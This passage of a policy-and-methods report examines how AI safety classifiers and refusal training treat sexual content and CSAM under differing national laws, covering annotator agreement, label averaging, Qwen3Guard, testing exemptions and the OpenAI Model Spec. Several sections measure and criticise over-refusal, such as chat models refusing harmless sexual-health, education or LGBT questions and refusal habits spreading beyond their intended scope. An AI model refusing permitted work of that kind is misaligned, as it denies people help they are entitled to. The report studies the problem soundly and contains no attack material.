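Agreement was low even within regions, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Between one region and the others, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. The researchers had chosen half the comments because they were likely to cause disagreement, so agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher. Still, a single annotator represents a whole region poorly. One group of people who answered a moral values questionnaire similarly reached 0.18, higher than any region.

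A more recent study, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), includes sexual content but combines it with other harms. In each of France, Italy and Sweden, two native speakers labeled 100 videos as harmful or not, using 13 categories based on TikTok's rules. The harmful videos were mainly nudity and sexually suggestive content in Italy and Sweden, but mainly dangerous activities and challenges in France.

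The two annotators agreed on 80.3% of all videos, with a kappa of 0.54. Kappa was 0.42 in France, 0.65 in Italy and 0.48 in Sweden. These figures measure agreement within each country, on different videos, so they do not show how far the French and Italians disagree with each other.

Kappa also depends on how common harmful videos are, so the scores do not show that the Italians were more consistent than the French either. Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 videos. If each flags 50 videos as harmful, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.60. If each flags only 20, chance agreement is 68% and kappa falls to 0.38. In the final labels, about half the Italian videos and a fifth of the French ones were harmful. This difference could account for most of the gap in kappa between the two countries.

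The rule's definition of "harmful" covered both content that TikTok prohibits for everyone and content that it restricts only for minors. Two annotators could therefore agree that a suggestive video was suitable for adults and still disagree about whether it was "harmful".

SEA-SafeguardBench is the Southeast Asian test whose rules include local norms. For one part of it, Tasawong and colleagues asked four people to label each prompt and response as "safe", "sensitive" or "harmful". The annotators agreed strongly on "safe" and "harmful" and least on "sensitive".

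About 52% of the prompts in this part were labeled "sensitive", partly because prompts without a clear majority got that label even if no annotator had chosen it.

The main tests then drop the middle label, "sensitive", because the guard models output only two labels. Tasawong and colleagues count sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. They reason that a chat model can still handle a sensitive prompt carefully, but a sensitive response may already contain something risky. This policy is reasonable, but it reflects the researchers' choice rather than the annotators' judgments.

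### What majority voting removes

Majority voting reduces independent mistakes. If three annotators apply the same rule and each independently mislabels 10% of items, the majority will be wrong on 2.8%. But if most annotators are likely to make the same mistake, voting makes that mistake more common. If each had a 69% chance of taking a young-looking adult for a minor, which was the error rate among the endocrinologists, a majority of three would be wrong 77% of the time.

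When annotators disagree about the rule, settling the label by vote can leave a country's law out of the data. Suppose three annotators, each applying their own country's law, decide whether it is legal to distribute an obviously stylised pornographic drawing of a fictional minor.

| Annotator's country | National rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Distributing fictional material is an offence | Prohibited |
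| Austria | Obviously unreal drawings are allowed | Permitted |
| Finland | Drawings are generally allowed | Permitted |
| **Majority label** | | **Permitted** |

All three annotators are right about their own law. If a dataset has 100 such drawings, the majority label will be "permitted" for every one. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would miss all 100 under German law.

Hiring more annotators in the same proportions would not change the result, because the majority would still vote the same way. But if the developer replaced the Finnish annotator with someone from another country that prohibits such drawings, all 100 labels would switch to "prohibited", although no law had changed.

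The German annotator would also look unreliable, because their label would differ from the majority's on every drawing. A quality check that removes annotators who often disagree with the others could exclude the only person applying German law.

Discussion can correct some mistakes that a vote would leave in place. Saffari and Pierri's annotators settled all 59 disagreements this way, and someone who had overlooked a detail in a video could change their mind. But if the German and Austrian annotators discussed the drawing, they could only confirm that their laws differ, and a dataset with one label per item could still reflect only one of those laws.

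Lee and colleagues avoided this by taking a majority vote within each country and keeping all five national labels. That method would preserve the German label for the drawing. It would still discard minority views within a country, which is a problem where the law refers to local standards, as American obscenity law partly does.

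## What conflicting labels do to training

A developer can keep minority labels by training on every annotator's label instead of only the majority label. But unless the data also include the country each label came from, the classifier learns an average that may not match any country's law.

### The average that a classifier learns

Let *w*ⱼ be the share of labels that jurisdiction *j* supplies, and let *y*ⱼ(*x*) be 1 if *j* prohibits item *x* and 0 if *j* permits it. If all annotators apply their own jurisdiction's law correctly, the share of "prohibited" labels on the item is *q* = Σ *w*ⱼ*y*ⱼ(*x*).

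During training, the classifier gives the item a probability *p* of being prohibited and incurs a penalty for each label. The usual penalty is −log *p* for a "prohibited" label and −log(1 − *p*) for a "permitted" one. The average penalty is therefore

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. Training pushes the penalty towards its minimum, so with enough data and a flexible enough model the classifier learns

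*p*(*x*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*y*ⱼ(*x*).

An item scores 1 if every country prohibits it and 0 if every country permits it. The shares affect the score only when countries disagree.

Suppose countries A, B and C supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the labels, and only C prohibits a certain drawing. The drawing's score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

| Label shares of A, B and C | Score | Threshold | Verdict in all three countries | Wrong in |
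|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Permitted | C |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Prohibited | A and B |
| 0.25, 0.15, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Prohibited | A and B |

In the last row, the developer has bought more labels from C, perhaps because annotators there charge less. This reverses the verdict in all three countries, although none has changed its law.

Separate thresholds for each country would help only sometimes. A threshold of 0.15 in C and 0.5 elsewhere gives the right verdict on this drawing. But an item that only B prohibits scores 0.3, and C's threshold would block it too, even though C allows it. No threshold can block an item that scores 0.2 and let through one that scores 0.3.

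The formula assumes that nothing in the item reveals where its label came from. But text reveals its language, so a classifier could learn to label Finnish and Japanese texts differently. Language is still a poor guide to law, because Germany and Austria share a language but treat obviously unreal drawings differently.

If the developer supplies the jurisdiction with each training item, the classifier can learn each *y*ⱼ(*x*) separately. Adding rules to an already trained classifier may not be enough. When Majumdar and colleagues gave a Llama Guard model Bluesky's full policy, it still did worse than the general model it was built from.

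### Why more labels do not settle a legal conflict

Random mistakes, unlike differences in definition, tend to average out. Suppose all three countries prohibit an item, but each annotator independently mislabels it one time in ten. The average label tends towards 0.9, which is still on the right side of a 0.5 threshold. A majority vote also becomes more reliable as labels are added. With eleven annotators, it would be wrong only 0.03% of the time.

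For the disputed drawing, extra labels only give a more precise estimate of the mix of annotators, and they don't make C's law any better represented. The average of 100 randomly drawn labels typically falls within about 0.04 of 0.2, and the average of 10,000 typically falls within about 0.004.

Real data contain both mistakes and conflicts. If each annotator makes a mistake with probability *e*, the expected score is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*. With an error rate of 10%, the drawing scores 0.26. If the developer removed every mistake, the score would fall to 0.2, which is still below the threshold of 0.5 and so still wrong for C.

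The score also doesn't show whether annotators disagreed about the law or about a fact, such as the age of the person in a photograph.

### How Qwen3Guard builds its "controversial" label

One response is to give disputed items their own label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a guard model that labels content safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial label covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or is disputed across applications. An operator can run the model in strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats them as safe.

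The Qwen Team had over 1.19 million training samples but few controversial ones, so it created that label from disagreements between models:

1. It divided the data evenly into parts A and B.
2. On part A, it trained a strict model and a loose model, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples.
3. It ran both models on part B and marked an item as controversial when their verdicts conflicted.
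4. It then trained two models on part B and used them to label part A.

Training on one part and labelling the other reduces the risk that a model simply repeats labels it has memorised.

The report contradicts itself about which ratio makes a model stricter. It first states that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a model more permissive, but then states that the strict model had extra safe examples and the loose model extra unsafe ones. The first statement fits the formula above, because more "safe" labels lower the score. The descriptions of the two models are therefore probably swapped, and anyone rebuilding the method should check this on a small sample.

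The formula also suggests which items this method catches. Suppose the strict model counts every unsafe example twice and the loose model counts every safe example twice. If a share *q* of an item's labels are "unsafe", the item scores 2*q*/(1 + *q*) in the strict model and *q*/(2 − *q*) in the loose one. At a threshold of 0.5, the two models disagree only if *q* is between one third and two thirds.

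| Share of "unsafe" labels | Strict model's score | Loose model's score | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | Safe |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.25 | Controversial |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.67 | Unsafe |

The drawing that only C prohibits has a share of 0.2, so both models would call it safe. It would become controversial only if the strict model counted each unsafe example more than four times. The Qwen Team tuned its ratios on a validation set, so it may have labeled a wider or narrower range of items controversial than this example does. Either way, a country that supplies few labels can disagree with all the others without making an item controversial.

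### What the controversial label does not record

The label is still useful because it identifies items near the border between safe and unsafe, which an operator may want to send to a human reviewer. It also lets an operator change how the model treats these items without retraining it.

A conflict between two models' labels does not show who disagrees or why. The models can conflict because countries have different laws, because the policy is vague, or because the training data contain few similar items. National law probably explains little of the conflict in Qwen3Guard. The team had several Qwen models vote on labels for unlabelled data, using a small set of human labels as a reference, and did not ask the models to apply different countries' laws.

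The training data was also uneven across languages, with Chinese and English making up 48.5% of the samples and German 3.0%. The team used machine translation to extend the data to 15 more languages. Unless someone relabelled the translations, a German sample could have a label that was given to the original Chinese or English text.

After creating the controversial labels, the team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct annotation errors. This can remove random mistakes, but if a dataset contained labels based on national law, the larger model might also change a German label that was right under German law.

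Two modes do not solve the problem either, because countries cannot be ranked from loose to strict. Distributing an uncensored explicit video of two consenting adults is generally illegal in Japan, but a German website may show it to adults. Distributing a stylised pornographic drawing of an invented minor with the genitals blurred is an offence in Germany but largely outside Japan's child-pornography statute. If Qwen3Guard labelled both items controversial, strict mode would block both and loose mode would allow both, so neither mode would be right in either country.

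### Who may hold CSAM for training and testing

For CSAM, a developer often can't collect the disputed items, because the law restricts who may hold them. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the law allows different groups to do, mainly from an American perspective.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
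| Access CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a service recognise a known file without keeping a copy of it. In some cases, developers may also extract embeddings, or numerical summaries, from CSAM found on their own platforms and use them to train a detector. Otherwise they must partner with a hotline or the police. Hotlines can provide limited, secure access, but they are not allowed to test whether an image generator produces CSAM. Police are allowed to, but Kale and colleagues note that they may lack the money or expertise.

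Developers therefore test substitutes or avoid the subject. Kale and colleagues, for example, trained image generators on separate pictures of people with blond hair and people wearing glasses. The generators could then produce blond people wearing glasses, although the training data had no pictures of that combination. This kind of test can show how a model combines concepts, but not whether a classifier draws a legal line correctly, because the substitute images are legal in every country.

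### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

Britain has begun to create an exception for testing. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were legally blocked from testing whether AI could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that most companies had relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

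Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test technology. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026. Ministers must make regulations before they can authorise anyone, and these can set conditions and create offences for breaching them. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, but AISI expects only a few organisations to qualify.

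The defence can cover offences including those on indecent photographs of children, prohibited drawings, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The government originally planned it for CSAM alone. Hanson said that widening it would improve protection for adults too, particularly women.

The permitted purposes are narrower. Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether a technology can create it. Checking whether an image generator's output filter fails would probably qualify, since a failure would let the generator produce such material. Measuring how well a separate classifier recognises existing images fits the wording less closely. It is unclear whether a tester could keep the generated images to train a classifier, although the act covers activities "in connection with" a permitted test.

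Even a broad British defence would apply only to British offences, so a company that generated test images in London could not assume it was legal for its American office to store them.

### Legal risk in the United States and Germany

American law has no comparable federal exception. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but these exemptions do not protect testers from stricter federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher who studies the subject, told the outlet that the most effective federal measure would be a narrowly drafted safe harbour for such tests. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to enable a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor", but a state law alone would not protect testers from federal law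 either.

A tester may not know whether a generated image is legal. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, argues that the answer can depend on the generator's training data. If those data included photographs of real abuse, the Constitution probably does not protect the image. If they did not, the image is probably protected speech unless it is obscene or depicts an identifiable child. Someone testing another company's generator may be unable to find out what it was trained on.

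Kale and colleagues say more simply that intentionally generating CSAM is illegal in the United States. They leave out the constitutional exception that Pfefferkorn describes, but a cautious company would probably follow their account anyway. When Pfefferkorn wrote, no court had ruled on whether the federal ban on realistic computer-generated images was constitutional.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in Germany, developers, researchers and company representatives may also be criminally liable as supporters of an offence a user commits by generating content, if they acted with at least conditional intent. The quality of a service's content moderation can affect whether they are liable. Developers therefore have a legal reason to build a good filter, but the law also limits the data they can use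 to build it.

### Unlawful images in the NudeNet dataset

A dataset can contain CSAM even when its creators try to avoid it. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult websites. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, it was used to train a nudity classifier.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that a dataset contained nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material, or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims. The dataset had been available on the website Academic Torrents since June 2019. The images were no longer available there after the charity sent a removal notice.

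The figure is about 0.1% of the collection. It is an incomplete count of unlawful images because the charity searched only for abuse material it already knew about. It also covers a broader category than many criminal laws do, and some of the images were only suspected cases. More than 130 showed children who were, or appeared to be, past puberty, the group whose age annotators find hardest to judge. A hotline that acts only on confirmed ages might have counted fewer.

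The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. In a review of 50 of these works, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model.

Such images can also teach a classifier the wrong distinction. If a dataset's labels record nudity but not age, a sexual image of a child gets the same label as a lawful nude image of an adult. A nudity filter might still block both, but a service that allowed adult nudity could not use that label to tell them apart.

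### What a classifier loses when examples are missing

Legal limits on possession can change the average in the formula. Suppose country C prohibits possessing the disputed drawing as well as distributing it. Annotators in C may be unable to view it lawfully, so they supply no labels for it. Only the "permitted" labels from A and B remain, so the drawing's score falls from 0.2 to 0 and the classifier becomes more confident that the drawing is permitted, although C prohibits it.

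Data from American platforms' reports can be skewed the other way. Pfefferkorn explains that a platform risks criminal liability and large fines if it fails to report CSAM, but is mostly immune if it reports something lawful. So platforms report drawings that the reporting law does not cover, and sometimes non-sexual pictures that parents have sent to doctors. A classifier trained to predict which images a platform reported would learn this caution along with the legal definition. Company instructions can have the opposite effect. A Meta training document told moderators to "err on the side of an adult" when they were unsure of someone's age.

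If a developer has no examples of CSAM, the classifier must extrapolate from lawful material. The developer could combine a nudity classifier with an age estimator and flag images that score highly on both. This would often flag the explicit photograph of the 19-year-old who looks younger. It could also flag lawful medical pictures and miss clothed but sexualised poses that many countries prohibit, because neither component contains the legal rule that separates these cases.

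Developers can write artificial prompts to train text classifiers, but Kale and colleagues warn that these may not resemble what offenders actually write. The law on text also varies more, so a company may be able to keep a fictional passage in one country but not in another.

Missing examples also make a classifier hard to test. Without any prohibited images, a developer can measure how often the classifier flags lawful material but not how often it catches prohibited material. If the developer had 20 prohibited images and the classifier found 18, its measured recall would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Twenty images would also be too few to compare drawings, photographs and generated images, let alone different countries' rules for each.

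Organisations that may lawfully hold CSAM can run larger tests, but Kale and colleagues note that they have no public benchmark for comparing their systems. Viewing the material can also cause trauma, so these organisations have good reason to limit the number of annotators. With fewer annotators, they get fewer independent judgements on the items where age and context are hardest to assess.

Hash matching avoids much of this work, but it recognises only known material. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, border officers' scans check devices against a police database of known CSAM and do not detect new images. A list of known files also reflects the law its compilers applied. An American list limited to photographs of real children would not help a German service find unlawful drawings.

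Letting a hotline train the classifier would solve the access problem but not the conflict between laws. If one national hotline supplied all the labels, its share in the formula would be 1, and the classifier would apply that hotline's rules wherever a company used it.

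## Refusal data carried from one country to another

Refusal data put judgements about sexual content into the chat model itself, where a company that deploys the model in another country cannot easily find or remove them.

### How a preference becomes a refusal

Besides example refusals and rewards from a guard model, developers use preference training, in which annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. This training can turn the preference of a modest majority into something close to a fixed rule. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a refusal when a user asks for an explicit love scene between adults. Developers commonly model such choices by scoring each answer. If *d* is the refusal's score minus the other answer's, the probability that an annotator prefers the refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A 70% preference therefore gives *d* = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

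The developer then trains the chat model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of refusal by e^(*d*/β), which here equals (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). The table assumes that the model originally refused half the time.

| β | Odds of refusal multiplied by | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% |
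| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.98% |

A β of 0.1 is common in direct preference optimisation, a widely used method that trains the model on the comparisons without a separate scoring model. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the effect will be weaker than in the last row. Even so, the annotators who would have allowed the scene have much less influence than their 30% share suggests.

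A classifier trained on the same annotators' verdicts would score the request at 0.7, and an operator could permit it by raising the threshold to 0.8. The chat model has no such threshold. An operator can tell it about local rules, but those instructions have to overcome a trained tendency. Without such instructions, the model usually doesn't know which country the user is in and treats a request from Berlin like one from Jakarta.

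### Who wrote and labelled the common datasets

Two of the most widely used datasets come from Peking University. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built BeaverTails, which has safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs. They took many of the questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which American crowdworkers wrote, and generated answers with Stanford University's Alpaca model. About 70 crowdworkers then labelled the pairs, and the researchers compared their pay with Beijing's minimum wage. An answer counts as safe only if it is harmless in all 14 categories, so a model can answer a risky question safely without refusing it.

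In 2024, the same group followed this with PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 19 categories and three severity levels. Human annotators worked with GPT-4 to label it. Two of the categories, on endangering national security and disrupting public order, resemble chapter headings in China's Criminal Law.

Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle created WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training examples and 1,725 test examples. Most of the training examples are synthetic, and GPT-4 labelled them. Three human annotators judged each test item. They agreed more on whether a model had refused (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72) than on whether the prompt was harmful (0.55).

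| Dataset | Source of prompts | Source of labels | Categories for sexual material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Largely American red-teaming data | Crowdworkers in China | Sexually explicit and adult content; child abuse |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Existing and newly generated prompts | Human annotators and GPT-4 | Sexual content |
| WildGuardMix | Mostly synthetic, some from real users | GPT-4 for training, human annotators for testing | Sexual content |
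| Aya red-teaming set | Native speakers of eight languages | The same native speakers | Non-consensual sexual content |

PKU-SafeRLHF has no category for child abuse, so its label alone does not show whether a sexual example concerns an adult or a child.

Each of these datasets is also hard to assign to one country. BeaverTails combines American questions, an American model's answers and Chinese annotators' judgements. WildGuardMix's training labels come from a model already trained to follow OpenAI's rules, so the labels probably reflect some of those rules. None of the four datasets records which country's law a label follows.

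The Aya red-teaming set, from Cohere's research lab, labels each harm "global" if people would widely recognise it, or "local" if understanding it requires knowledge of a particular culture or history. These labels help identify prompts that need a local reviewer, but they don't name the place, and the prompt's language is a poor substitute. A "local" prompt in French could concern France, Senegal or Quebec.

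### What translation carries over

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French. They assessed each language separately, because a dataset that covers many languages may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them.

The Aya set contains original French prompts about sexual content. All the Hausa material on this subject was translated, and all the Swahili material was "transcreated", meaning that native speakers had adapted a translation to the culture. Both African languages had original datasets on hate speech and harassment. Researchers had evidently been able to collect local data, but not on sexual content.

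If an American annotator labeled a question about contraception for teenagers as unsafe, the Hausa version usually keeps that label, even if no one in Nigeria or Niger has considered it. The opposite error, treating harmful content as safe, is also possible because a translated dataset contains only the harms its English-language authors thought of. Onuoha and colleagues point out that people often express sexual content through idioms and indirect language, which translated prompts tend to miss.

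Translation can also damage the rules themselves. UbuntuGuard, a 2026 synthetic safety dataset, includes both policies and conversations and uses a minimum translation-quality score of 70.

| Material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

The Hausa policies scored below the minimum, but the creators released them anyway. The Hausa conversations scored high, which suggests that the problem was the formal language of the policies. That matters because a model trained on this material depends on the policy to determine what is allowed. In each language, one native speaker checked only 20 sampled pairs.

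Refusals do not transfer fully between languages. Onuoha and colleagues cite a test in which the refusal rate was about 90% for harmful English prompts and about 40% for Hausa ones. The test had only 14 prompts per language, all about physical violence, so it is weak evidence about sexual content. But if the pattern holds more widely, a bilingual Nigerian could find the same model stricter in English than in Hausa. One country's standard for what to refuse would then apply everywhere, but most strongly in the languages of the refusal data.

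### China's banks of questions to refuse and to answer

China is unusual in setting numerical targets for both refusals and over-refusals. The targets are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. They are largely unchanged from TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The standard is formally voluntary, but it sets out what assessors expect in the security assessment that providers must pass before offering many public services.

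| Test bank | Minimum size | What it covers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each | Refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | Subjects including China's political system, culture and history, and gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each | Refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more |
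| General content test | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more |

Sexual content shares a single entry with violence, which covers promoting "violence, obscenity and pornography" and belongs to a group of risks described as violating core socialist values. A provider could therefore meet the minimum for this risk with 20 questions, only a few of them about sex. The list does not define obscenity and has no separate entry for sexual material about minors.

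Chinese law defines obscenity more precisely than the standard does. Article 367 of the Criminal Law excludes scientific works on human physiology and medicine from that definition, as well as erotic works of artistic value. The sexual-health leaflet should therefore be lawful, and a chat model that refused to help write it would be over-refusing.

The standard's second bank might not reveal this, because a low overall rate of over-refusal can hide a complete refusal to discuss one subject. Suppose a provider has 500 questions that the model should answer, including 20 on health, and the model refuses all 20. A random sample of 300 would contain 12 of them on average, or 4% of the sample. The model would usually pass if it answered almost everything else.

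These targets apply to services for the public in China, but they could affect users elsewhere. If a Chinese developer meets them by training refusals into a model and then publishes the weights, an operator in Brazil who uses the model gets those refusals too. The published model may not contain those refusals if the developer used separate filters instead. The standard tests the service's behaviour, so a passing score does not show which method the provider used.

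### Developers' rules on sexual text

Companies also set their own rules. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real" (OpenAI, 2025). Developers and users cannot override this rule. By contrast, countries are almost evenly divided on whether to prohibit fictional sexual text about minors.

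The rule exempts non-graphic educational material and people's accounts of harm they suffered, so a model may help with the leaflet or discuss a user's experience of abuse. Literary merit is not grounds for an exception, so the model should refuse to write a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher and offer to write about the consequences without sexual detail.

The ban also covers translating or otherwise changing text that the user supplies, which OpenAI generally allows for other sensitive material because the user already has the text. A translator working on a lawful novel therefore could not get help with an explicit scene between two 17-year-olds.

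The rules on adults are looser. Under the 2025 text, models should not generate erotica or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in appropriate contexts such as science, history, news or art. A "steamy" story about two adults is acceptable if it isn't explicit. In one example, refusing to explain what happens during intercourse counts as a violation, so OpenAI regards over-refusal on sexual health as an error.

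Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI loosened its rules on erotica in February 2025 to move away from what the company called "AI paternalism". OpenAI later planned an adult mode for ChatGPT, but Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the mode had no launch date and that the limits on erotica still applied.

The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, including minimising harm and supporting human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy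 and practice, so the 2025 wording is probably still a good guide to how OpenAI treats sexual text. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the new document, so their behaviour can differ from the published rules.

Other developers agree with OpenAI about minors but not always about adults. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 defined a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction" and generally prohibited sexually explicit content. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. xAI has allowed Grok to produce sexual content about adults while prohibiting the sexualisation of children. A German adult who wants help with lawful erotica may therefore get different answers from different companies, but all of them should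 refuse a Spanish novelist who wants help with an explicit scene about a minor.

Local law can make OpenAI's rules stricter but not more permissive. The 2025 Model Spec tells models to follow applicable law, including local law in local deployments. If a model leaves something out because the law is stricter than OpenAI's own limits, it must tell the user what kind of information it removed and why. OpenAI does not require a similar notice when its own rule is stricter than the law, so the Spanish novelist may not learn that the restriction comes from the company.

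Rules can also be stricter for younger users. OpenAI added principles for teenage users that put their safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals. These principles could affect the answers to a 17-year-old's questions about sex, even in a country where the age of consent is 14.

Users who break the rule can now lose access. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced what it describes as interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that ChatGPT warns users who seek material that sexualises children and suspends their accounts for 24 hours. Repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently. If the system treats fiction as the Model Spec does, a novelist could be suspended for requesting text that is lawful where they live.

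### Arguments over a uniform rule stricter than many laws

Using the same refusal rules in every country is practical because a chat model often doesn't know a user's age, location or purpose, and some laws depend on these facts. Portuguese law, for example, treats a sexual passage in a novel differently from the same passage in a message to a minor. A model that refuses to write either cannot help someone groom a child by mistaking the message for fiction. The company also doesn't have to check whether a user who claims to be in Spain is there.

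American obscenity law can apply to text, so an American company may face some legal risk at home when it serves a user in a more permissive country. A refusal also restricts an author less than a criminal ban does, because the author can still write and publish the scene without the model.

Critics can reply that countries have reasons for leaving fiction lawful. In *Ashcroft*, for example, the US Supreme Court noted that no child takes part in making it. Courts can also consider a work's literary value, but OpenAI's rule on minors makes no exception for it. If every large developer has the same rule, switching providers won't help an author with a lawful project.

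Lu and colleagues found that refusals spread to similar prompts, so the ban may also affect requests it was not meant to cover, such as teenagers' questions about contraception and children's reports of abuse. OpenAI's written exceptions allow both, but a model can learn the ban better than the exceptions.

The case for applying the same refusal rule in every country is strong for explicit text about minors, because wrongly answering a request could help an abuser and refusing affects relatively few lawful projects. The case is weaker for erotica about adults, which German law allows adults to read, and weakest for health information. A developer that keeps the strict rule on minors should therefore measure how often its models wrongly refuse educational requests that the rule permits.

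### Measured over-refusal on health, education and LGBT questions

Few published tests measure this directly. XSTest, a widely used English test from 2023, has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, none of which is sexual health. OR-Bench, a larger test from 2024, includes a sexual category, but its score for that category does not separate health questions from requests for mild erotica.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) provide better evidence on language in *IndicSafe*. They wrote 500 prompts in English, had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages, and ran ten chat models on the translations. GPT-4o then classified all 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Refusals made up 18.4% of the answers, and some models refused harmless prompts in scripts with little training data.

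The 18.4% refusal rate does not measure over-refusal, because only 125 of the 500 prompts were harmless controls and most of the others were harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than average, at 27%, but many of those refusals may have been correct.

The label was the same in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. This figure probably exaggerates the differences between languages. Suppose a model behaved identically in every language and GPT-4o labelled each answer correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. All 12 labels would then be correct for only 0.9¹², or 28%, of prompts. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.64, so labelling errors could explain much of the inconsistency, though not systematic differences such as a model refusing harmless prompts more often in one script than in another.

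Pattnayak and Chowdhuri covered health misinformation and discrimination by gender and caste, but had no category for sexual health or LGBT subjects. Their results show that over-refusal can vary by language, but not whether it does for sex education. They also did not vary national law, using only one set of Urdu prompts although Urdu speakers in India and Pakistan live under different laws.

Some of the clearest evidence on LGBT subjects concerns training data. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a large collection of English web pages from which Google had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. They read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. The samples were small, and removing a page is different from refusing a question.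 But a model trained on this data learns from fewer ordinary uses of these words, which could make it more likely to associate them with sexual content.

Even a direct test of refusals on LGBT questions would need to specify which country's rules it applied. Refusing to describe gay and straight couples as socially equal is over-refusal in Germany but complies with the law in Russia, where Article 6.21 prohibits such a description.

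## How differing definitions change test scores

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 items. Every policy prohibits 200 of them and permits 700. A strict policy prohibits the other 100, but a permissive policy allows them. A narrow classifier flags only the 200 items that every policy prohibits, while a broad classifier also flags the 100 disputed ones.

| | F1 of the narrow classifier | F1 of the broad classifier |
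|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Strict policy | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Under the permissive policy, the broad classifier has 100 false positives, so its precision falls to 200/300. Under the strict policy, the narrow classifier misses 100 items, so its recall falls to 200/300. Changing the policy reverses the ranking, although neither classifier has changed.

Most countries will prohibit some of the disputed items and allow others. If a country prohibits *k* of the 100, the narrow classifier's F1 is 400/(400 + *k*) and the broad classifier's is (400 + 2*k*)/(500 + *k*). The narrow classifier scores higher when *k* is 44 or less, and the broad one does otherwise.

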